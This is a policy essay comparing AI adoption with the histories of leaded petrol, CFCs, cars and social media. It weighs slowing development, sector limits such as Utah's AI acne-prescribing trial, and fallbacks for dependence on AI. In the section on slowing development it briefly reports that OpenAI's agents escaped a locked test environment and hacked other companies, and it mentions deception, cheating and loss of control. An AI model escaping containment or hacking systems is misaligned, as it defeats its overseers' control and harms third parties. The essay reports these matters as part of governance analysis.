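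This history fits premise 5 poorly. Fifty years passed between the first warning and the first American limits, but for most of that time nobody in power tried to remove the lead. Once they tried, the removal went fairly quickly. Needleman and Gee think an equally effective alcohol additive was available all along, although Midgley had estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Weak research and organised opposition explain the delay better than technical entanglement does. Stopping the sales did not undo the harm, since the lead remains in the soil and the damage to children's brains is mostly permanent.

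### CFCs

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers began to sell around 1930. They replaced refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire, so by the standards of the time they were a safety measure. Companies later used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Testing a refrigerator could not have revealed this, because the harm came from the combined output of hundreds of millions of products that each worked as intended. Ozone depletion is a clear case of premise 3 outside AI.

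Production of the two main CFCs had grown by more than 10 per cent a year since 1960, to about 800,000 tonnes. At that rate, more than half of all the CFCs ever made came from the previous seven years. This is the simplest way speed can make an undiscovered harm worse. When use grows quickly, most of the exposure happens shortly before the discovery, and each extra year of delay adds more harm than the last.

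Governments responded faster to CFCs than they had to lead. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve production by the end of the century. They soon strengthened the treaty to require a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest.

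Several circumstances helped the Montreal Protocol phase out CFCs. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. DuPont had resisted regulation, but it backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid for poorer countries to convert their factories. Consumers gave up little, since the new refrigerators kept food just as cold.

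Some of the first substitutes for CFCs still damaged ozone a little, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce in 2016. CFCs last for decades in the air. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state around 2040, and over Antarctica around 2066.

### Social media

According to Pew's surveys, 5 per cent of American adults used social media in 2005, and half did by 2011. That year the American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" among the young. Experts still disagree about whether social media has done widespread harm to young people's mental health. In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, said that nobody could yet conclude it was safe enough for them. Later that year a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social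 media changes adolescents' health across the population.

Rapid adoption is part of the reason for the uncertainty. Once nearly every teenager uses a product, researchers have few non-users to compare them with, and those few differ in other ways. Facebook's first two years were an exception, because the company opened to American colleges a few at a time. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared colleges that already had Facebook with those that didn't yet, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. Their paper appeared in 2022, about sixteen years after such evidence could last be collected. They studied college students in the mid-2000s, so the finding may not apply to children using today's apps.

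Quitting a social media app is technically easy, but it is socially hard when everyone else stays. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students in 2023 how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was about $59 if everyone else stayed on. But they would have paid an average of about $28 to have nearly all the students at their university, themselves included, leave together. On average, then, the students used an app that they would rather nobody had, which is the kind of trap described in premise 1.

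Australia has tried to take all children under 16 off social media at once, through a ban on accounts that took effect on 10 December 2025. Whether or not the ban helps children, researchers can compare Australia with other countries.

### The dates side by side

| Technology | First sale or use | Spread | Credible warning | Major action | Years from warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, US | 1883, factory motor | Half of factory power by about 1920 (37 years) | 1880s, fires and electrocutions | 1897, national wiring code | About 10 to 15 |
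| Car, US | 1908, Model T | Half of families by the late 1920s (about 20 years) | 1924, national conference | 1966, national safety standards | 42 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1923 | 70% of petrol by 1937 (14 years) | 1922 | 1973, limits on lead | 51 |
| CFCs, worldwide | About 1930 | 800,000 tonnes a year by 1974 (44 years) | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 |
| Social media, US and Australia | 2004, Facebook | Half of American adults by 2011 (7 years) | 2011, still disputed | 2025, Australian ban for under-16s | 14 |

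Several of these dates are matters of judgement. If the first death counts as the warning about cars, the interval in the last column becomes 67 years. If the first state speed limit for cars, in 1901, also counts as the action, the interval becomes two years. For CFCs, counting the American ban on their use in spray cans as the action would shorten the interval from 13 years to four.

Even so, action did not come sooner for technologies that spread more slowly. The car took about three times as long as social media to reach half of its market, and Americans waited three times as long for action on it. Governments acted about four times as fast on CFCs as on leaded petrol, even though the warning about CFCs came after more than forty years of use and the warning about leaded petrol came before the first sale.

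Premise 4, that people discover harms late, fits CFCs better than it fits cars and lead, whose harms people knew about early but were slow to act on. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* quotes a similar judgement from the agency's earlier work, that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information. If that is right, extra time is worth much less than models of learning imply, unless somebody has the power and the motive to use it.

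### Missed warnings and false alarms

All five technologies drew attention because people came to worry about them. The same is true of the hazards in the European Environment Agency's larger collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which include mercury, tobacco smoke and pesticides. An editor and advisers picked the topics, and nearly all the historical ones are missed warnings, where evidence existed and nobody acted on it. The collection therefore cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right, though the agency draws sensible lessons from it, such as monitoring for longer and comparing a product with its alternatives.

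According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency looked for false alarms to include in the first volume, in 2001, but found none strong enough. It kept the Millennium Bug in mind as a candidate, and that example shows how hard false alarms are to identify. Programmers spent years repairing computers that could not handle the year 2000, and little went wrong, as one would expect whether the alarm was false or the repairs worked.

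For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called over-regulation in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They judged about a third to be real risks and another third still uncertain. They found only four false alarms, including the warning labels on the sweetener saccharin and the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu epidemic that never came. They concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

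Their definition makes that conclusion easier to reach. A case counts only if a government took preventive measures and scientists are now highly confident that the feared harm did not exist. A critic at Cambridge Network objected to the first condition. It excludes, for example, the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, because no government restricted the vaccine, although frightened parents in Britain refused it for their children. The second condition is also strict, because little new evidence of a product's safety emerges after a government bans it.

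Nuclear power is the most important of the excluded cases. Critics argue that American fears after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped new plants and left the country burning more fossil fuel. Hansen and Tickner reply that costs had already ended the boom, and their evidence is good. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants. But they also dismiss the case partly because the halt was never an official ban. That reason is weak, because if excessive caution did lead to more coal burning, it contributed to deaths from the smoke whether or not there was a ban.

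Counting false alarms also means judging decisions by how they turned out. In 1976 officials remembered that the influenza pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans, and $135 million for vaccines seemed cheap by comparison. Buying them may have been a reasonable decision even though the feared epidemic never came. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, so that officials could decide later whether to use it. Others thought distribution would then take too long.

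### What the comparison supports

On premise 2, the historical record is consistent with the surveys on adoption. Social media took seven years to reach half of American adults, while generative AI reached more than half of those under 65 in three years. Of the five technologies, only electrification has a good record of integration, and its integration took decades longer than the first purchases. Sceptics therefore have only one historical precedent, though it is a strong one.

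The record supports premise 3 more strongly than the other premises. The 1965 blackout and the damage to the ozone layer were both shared harms that inspecting a single factory or refrigerator would not have revealed.

Premise 4 remains largely untested. A proper test would compare the same technology in two similar countries, one of which adopted it much faster, and none of these histories offers that. Cars and leaded petrol show that a gradual spread is not enough to prevent harm. Many countries adopted leaded petrol years after the American warnings, despite having every opportunity to learn from them. CFCs show that fast growth can enlarge a harm before anyone knows about it, and the wiring code shows that people can make good use of a slow start. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* states that the world has become faster at adopting technology and slower at making policy,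 but five cases from different fields can't confirm a trend.

Premise 5 depends largely on whether something else can do the same job. Drivers and shoppers hardly noticed the end of lead and CFCs, because these were ingredients that could be replaced while people kept their cars and refrigerators. No country has given up cars or electricity. If AI is a general-purpose technology, it is more like electricity than like lead or CFCs. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude with other models resembles a change of refrigerant, so it provides little evidence of how an organisation would manage without AI.

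The cases also leave out technologies that spread quickly and did little harm. Pocket calculators entered schools in the 1970s amid warnings that children would forget how to do arithmetic. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept their skills, except in one grade. Including more such cases would make premise 4 look weaker.

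### How AI differs

Some differences make AI less worrying than these precedents. A company can correct a model on its own servers far more quickly than an industry can change a fuel that old engines and refineries depend on. AI also leaves behind no residue like the lead that petrol left in the soil. Within months of ChatGPT's release, people began to study AI's social effects, many of them at universities and in governments, whereas in the 1930s almost nobody outside the industry was studying leaded petrol.

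Other differences make AI harder to govern. Lead is the same substance in every car, so one limit in grams per gallon of gasoline could cover the whole country, and a study from 1925 would still have been relevant in 1965. AI has thousands of uses, and a study of one model may come out after customers have stopped using it. Doctors can measure lead in a child's blood, and satellites can measure ozone. Nobody has a comparable way to measure people's loss of judgement or a government's declining need for its citizens. Researchers may therefore still be arguing about those harms fifteen years later, as they have been with social media.

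A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, as was the case with CFCs, so governments have few parties to negotiate with. But DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it expected to sell the replacement, while AI companies have no other product that would earn as much. Anyone with enough computers can also run an open-weight model, whereas making CFCs required a chemical plant.

AI use leaves far better records than petrol use did. A supplier can see what its customers ask for, how often they accept the answer and how quickly they come to rely on the system, so it could notice some harms long before they appeared in public statistics. But those records belong to the suppliers, much as the research on lead belonged to the companies that sold it. A regulator who wanted to know whether hospitals were handing over more decisions to AI each year would have to ask the suppliers, which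 profit from the increase.

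## Slowing adoption, keeping it reversible, or preparing for failure

A government might accept that dependence on AI creates shared risks but doubt that speed is the main cause, and still want to act before every hospital relies on the same few models. It could slow the adoption of AI, make deployments easier to undo, or prepare people to cope when AI fails. These responses have different drawbacks and address different premises of the argument.

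### Slowing development

In 2026 most calls to slow AI concerned laboratories' development of new models. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Axios reported.

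The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "the frontier of automated AI development", in which advanced models help build their successors. The newsletter writer thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In September Amodei asked for a slowdown to allow more time for safety research. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real systems, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

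The plan Amodei published in November would put much of this into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* sets out its five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests, give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block a model it judged unsafe. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to help build the next one.

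This rule would delay the next model by less than the wait itself, because researchers could keep using the old model during it. Suppose the next model takes six months to build using the old model and three using the new one. After a 60-day wait, researchers have done a third of the work, and they finish the rest with the new model in two months, for a total of four months instead of three. With a 90-day wait, the total is four and a half months.

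Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The main drawback for a company is losing its lead over competitors. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Everyone who would have benefited from the new model also has to wait.

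Slowing development mainly addresses premise 4, because people get more time to learn what a model does before a more capable one replaces it. Studies of AI in hospitals and schools would also stay relevant for longer. But slowing development does little about premises 3 and 5, because the imaginary hospital could still become entangled with the model it already had. It might even speed up integration, since managers waiting for a better model would have less reason to keep waiting.

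### China and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, objects that China would not slow down. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said in September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To ‘Step Aside’*. Amodei also rejects a full pause, partly for this reason, so the dispute is about shorter delays. If the United States were a year ahead, it could delay each of several generations of models by six weeks and keep its lead, but two such delays would use up a three-month lead.

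Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and wants Congress to protect it by tightening export controls on AI chips. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei notes, as one small sign of cooperation, that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Sacks also calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the argument that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and small developers cannot. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could ruin a start-up that earns $3 million. If small suppliers closed, more hospitals would end up sharing a model, and the law would have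 worsened the problem described in premise 3. A law could exempt small developers, but safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

In September Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down without a law. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as arguing that caution is good business, because the companies set the frontier themselves and would face enormous liability claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. This is a fair challenge to companies that ask for rules while they continue to race. But a company that waits alone falls behind companies that don't, which is the structural problem in premise 1. Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone and has adopted one of 14 days for itself. Competition may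 not be the only reason for the gap, since Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor at once, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. In a second post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that the audits would constrain companies. A company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment elsewhere. Evaluators inside the laboratories have also received less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

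### Slowing deployment, sector by sector

A limit on deployment restricts what hospitals, banks or schools may do with models that already exist. About 40 American states have passed laws on how far clinicians can use AI in patient care, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Such limits directly slow integration, so they address premises 2 and 4, and they leave an organisation with less to undo if premise 5 is true. They also let a government allow the least dangerous uses first, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

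The objection from international competition is weaker here, because a hospital in Ohio does not compete with one in Shanghai for patients. It is stronger for exporters and banks, which can lose customers to foreign competitors, and strongest for armies.

Regulatory capture can also favour the old way of doing things, since the people who know a sector best often earn their living from it. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, has said that AI should not practise medicine on its own and doubts that it can meet the standards required of doctors. He may be right, but the association's members could also lose work to AI.

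A regulator has a better chance of slowing the integration of AI than of slowing its adoption. Limits on deployment are easy to evade at first. For example, a doctor whose hospital isn't allowed to buy an agent can still ask a chatbot for advice on a personal phone. But a hospital can't rebuild its records and staffing around AI without anyone noticing.

Governments also influence the pace of AI adoption through what they pay for. In July 2026, officials at Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, proposed a new payment category for medical services performed by software. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that paying a fee for each use could increase use without clearly improving patients' health, because each extra use costs the supplier almost nothing. A government that wanted to slow adoption could start by changing such fees instead of banning the software.

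### Utah's acne trial

Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults in Utah without a doctor's visit. Patients photograph their faces and fill in a medical history. The software then scores the acne and chooses from eight topical treatments. It is not allowed to prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it also excludes patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system.

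The state relaxes its supervision in stages, which HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes.

| Patients | What doctors check | When |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription | Before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription | Afterwards, once a week |
| Everyone later | At least 10 per cent | Afterwards, once a month |

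Nolla can advance only if doctors agree with at least 95 per cent of the app's prescriptions and the app misses no "hard stop", a patient whom it should have sent to a doctor. Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the app's output.

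The trial's permission expires after twelve months unless the state renews it, whereas most organisations keep using an AI system until somebody decides to stop. If the trial ended, patients could go back to their dermatologists, who are still practising.

Caution about AI prescribing can mean higher bills for patients. The app in Utah's acne treatment pilot costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has a shortage of health workers and long waiting times (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

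The stages are a weak test for rare mistakes. If ten of the first 100 patients were hard stops, an app that normally missed one in ten hard stops would have about a one-in-three chance of catching all ten. Nolla's chief medical adviser says the company had already tested more than 10,000 cases, which helps if those cases resembled real patients. In the last stage, if the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and a software update made ten of them wrong, checking 10 per cent of the month's prescriptions would miss all ten about a third of the time.

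An earlier trial in Utah shows that having the power to stop a deployment does not guarantee that anyone will use that power. In January 2026 the state let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI. On 20 April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the programme, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The AI office declined, but the state removed two drugs from the programme's list. Nolla then met the board before its own launch, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

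The office that approved the trial also decided whether to suspend it, and officials rarely like to admit that they approved something too soon. The state may still have been right to continue, but it could avoid this conflict by setting the conditions for stopping before a trial begins, such as a number of serious adverse events that would end it automatically.

### Harms that appear only at scale

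Even a perfect review of 500 prescriptions would miss harms that depend on how many people use the app. Doctors sometimes treat acne with antibiotic gels, and resistant bacteria spread more easily when more people use an antibiotic. If Nolla's list included such a gel, 500 patients would have no measurable effect on resistance in Utah, but 100,000 might. Dermatologists might also lose skill at treating acne if enough patients used the app instead, but losing 500 patients would not cause this.

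A trial can reveal more of these harms if it covers nearly everyone in one place instead of a few people in each of many places. If every clinic in one town used the app for two years, researchers could compare the town with its neighbours, measure resistance and test whether local doctors had lost skill. Facebook's spread from college to college allowed a similar comparison by accident.

This design partly answers Gans's objection that small trials teach little about how people deal with one another. But it takes years, and people in the chosen town bear the risk for everyone else. A register of suppliers and practice in working without the model would still be more useful for nationwide outages.

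### Exits, fallbacks and rehearsals

An organisation can make its AI deployment easier to undo, starting with the contract. The EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days. A hospital could ask its AI supplier for the same help, and for the hospital's records, instructions and past decisions in a form that another supplier's agents can read. It would also need a replacement that had already passed its security checks. The Pentagon had no such replacement when it set out to remove Claude. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money, and the hospital would still depend on AI after switching.

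An organisation can manage without AI only if it keeps people who know the old method. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly because an enemy could attack or jam the satellites. Keeping this fallback took only a few hours of each student's time.

The imaginary hospital's fallback would cost more. Keeping a fifth of its clerks would cost $600,000 a year, 30 per cent of the $2 million the agents save. In an outage, those clerks could handle only the most urgent claims. Because rivals that kept no clerks would have lower costs, many hospitals would keep a fallback only if a regulator or insurer required all hospitals to have one.

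A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Netflix wrote a program that switches off its servers at random during working hours, so its engineers have to build a service that survives such failures. A hospital could not safely do that to patient care, but it could process claims by hand for one day a quarter. The first rehearsal would probably slow payments and annoy the staff. It would also show, before an emergency, whether the forms were out of date and whether the insurers still had anyone to receive them.

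These measures address premise 5 directly, and also address the shared outages in premise 3. The more a government could rely on them, the less reason it would have to slow adoption.

### Preparing for failure

Controls on AI developers become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper and more people can build or copy a given model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that governments should also reduce the harm a given AI capability does once it has spread. The paper distinguishes avoiding a harmful use, defending against it so that it does no initial damage, and remedying any damage that still occurs. Its examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Because AI keeps changing, the paper recommends that society repeatedly identify risks, choose responses and put them into practice.

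A cyberattack that did not depend on AI illustrates avoidance, defense and remedy. In February 2024, criminals disabled Change Healthcare, a company that processed insurance claims for a large share of American hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Police could have helped to avoid the attack by making such crimes riskier. The login page the criminals used lacked a second identity check, which might have defended against the attack. The remedies worked better. The company's owner lent billions of dollars to clinics and hospitals that had stopped receiving payments, and Medicare paid some of them in advance.

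Remedies can weaken the motive to prepare. If hospitals expect a loan whenever a claims system fails, they have less reason to pay for clerks or a second supplier. A government could reduce this problem by lending on better terms to hospitals that have kept a working fallback.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger case for resilience, because they think restricting who may have powerful AI is itself dangerous. Such restrictions leave the technology with a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone, and deprive defenders of tools such as models that find software flaws before criminals do.

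Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request to write a persuasive email could come from a salesperson or a fraudster, and the recipient's email filter has a better chance of distinguishing the two. They prefer measures that help whichever forecast of AI proves right, such as better cyber-security, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

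This is persuasive for harms that people can see and recover from, but it helps less with gradual disempowerment. By the time people agreed that something had failed, they might have lost the influence needed to fix it. Resilience against that danger would require keeping people able to do the work and overrule the decisions, which brings back the cost of fallbacks.

### Whether resilience can keep up with reliance

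Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on resilience partly because they expect integration to take decades. If it happens faster, software defences could still keep up, but skills and institutions are less likely to. Anthropic found and fixed its 18,000 security issues within weeks, and AI can speed up this kind of work for defenders as well as attackers. Training clerks, changing a medical curriculum or passing a law takes much longer, and a better model shortens those tasks only a little.

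Suppose that 60 of a region's 300 hospitals adopt agents each year, and that its inspectors can help 30 hospitals a year build and rehearse a fallback. After five years, all 300 hospitals use agents but only 150 have a fallback. The rest get one over the following five years.

The region could instead let a hospital adopt agents only once its fallback works. No hospital would then use agents unprepared, but the last would have to wait ten years to adopt them. Over that decade, hospitals would spend a combined 750 years without agents that they would otherwise have spent using them without a fallback. The rule is worth having only if a hospital is worse off using agents without a fallback than having no agents at all, counting the effects on its patients and neighbours.

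That may be true of agents that run the wards but not of agents that write letters, so a region would do better to apply the rule only to some uses. It could also hire more inspectors. With twice as many, all 300 hospitals could adopt agents within five years, each with a working fallback from the start.
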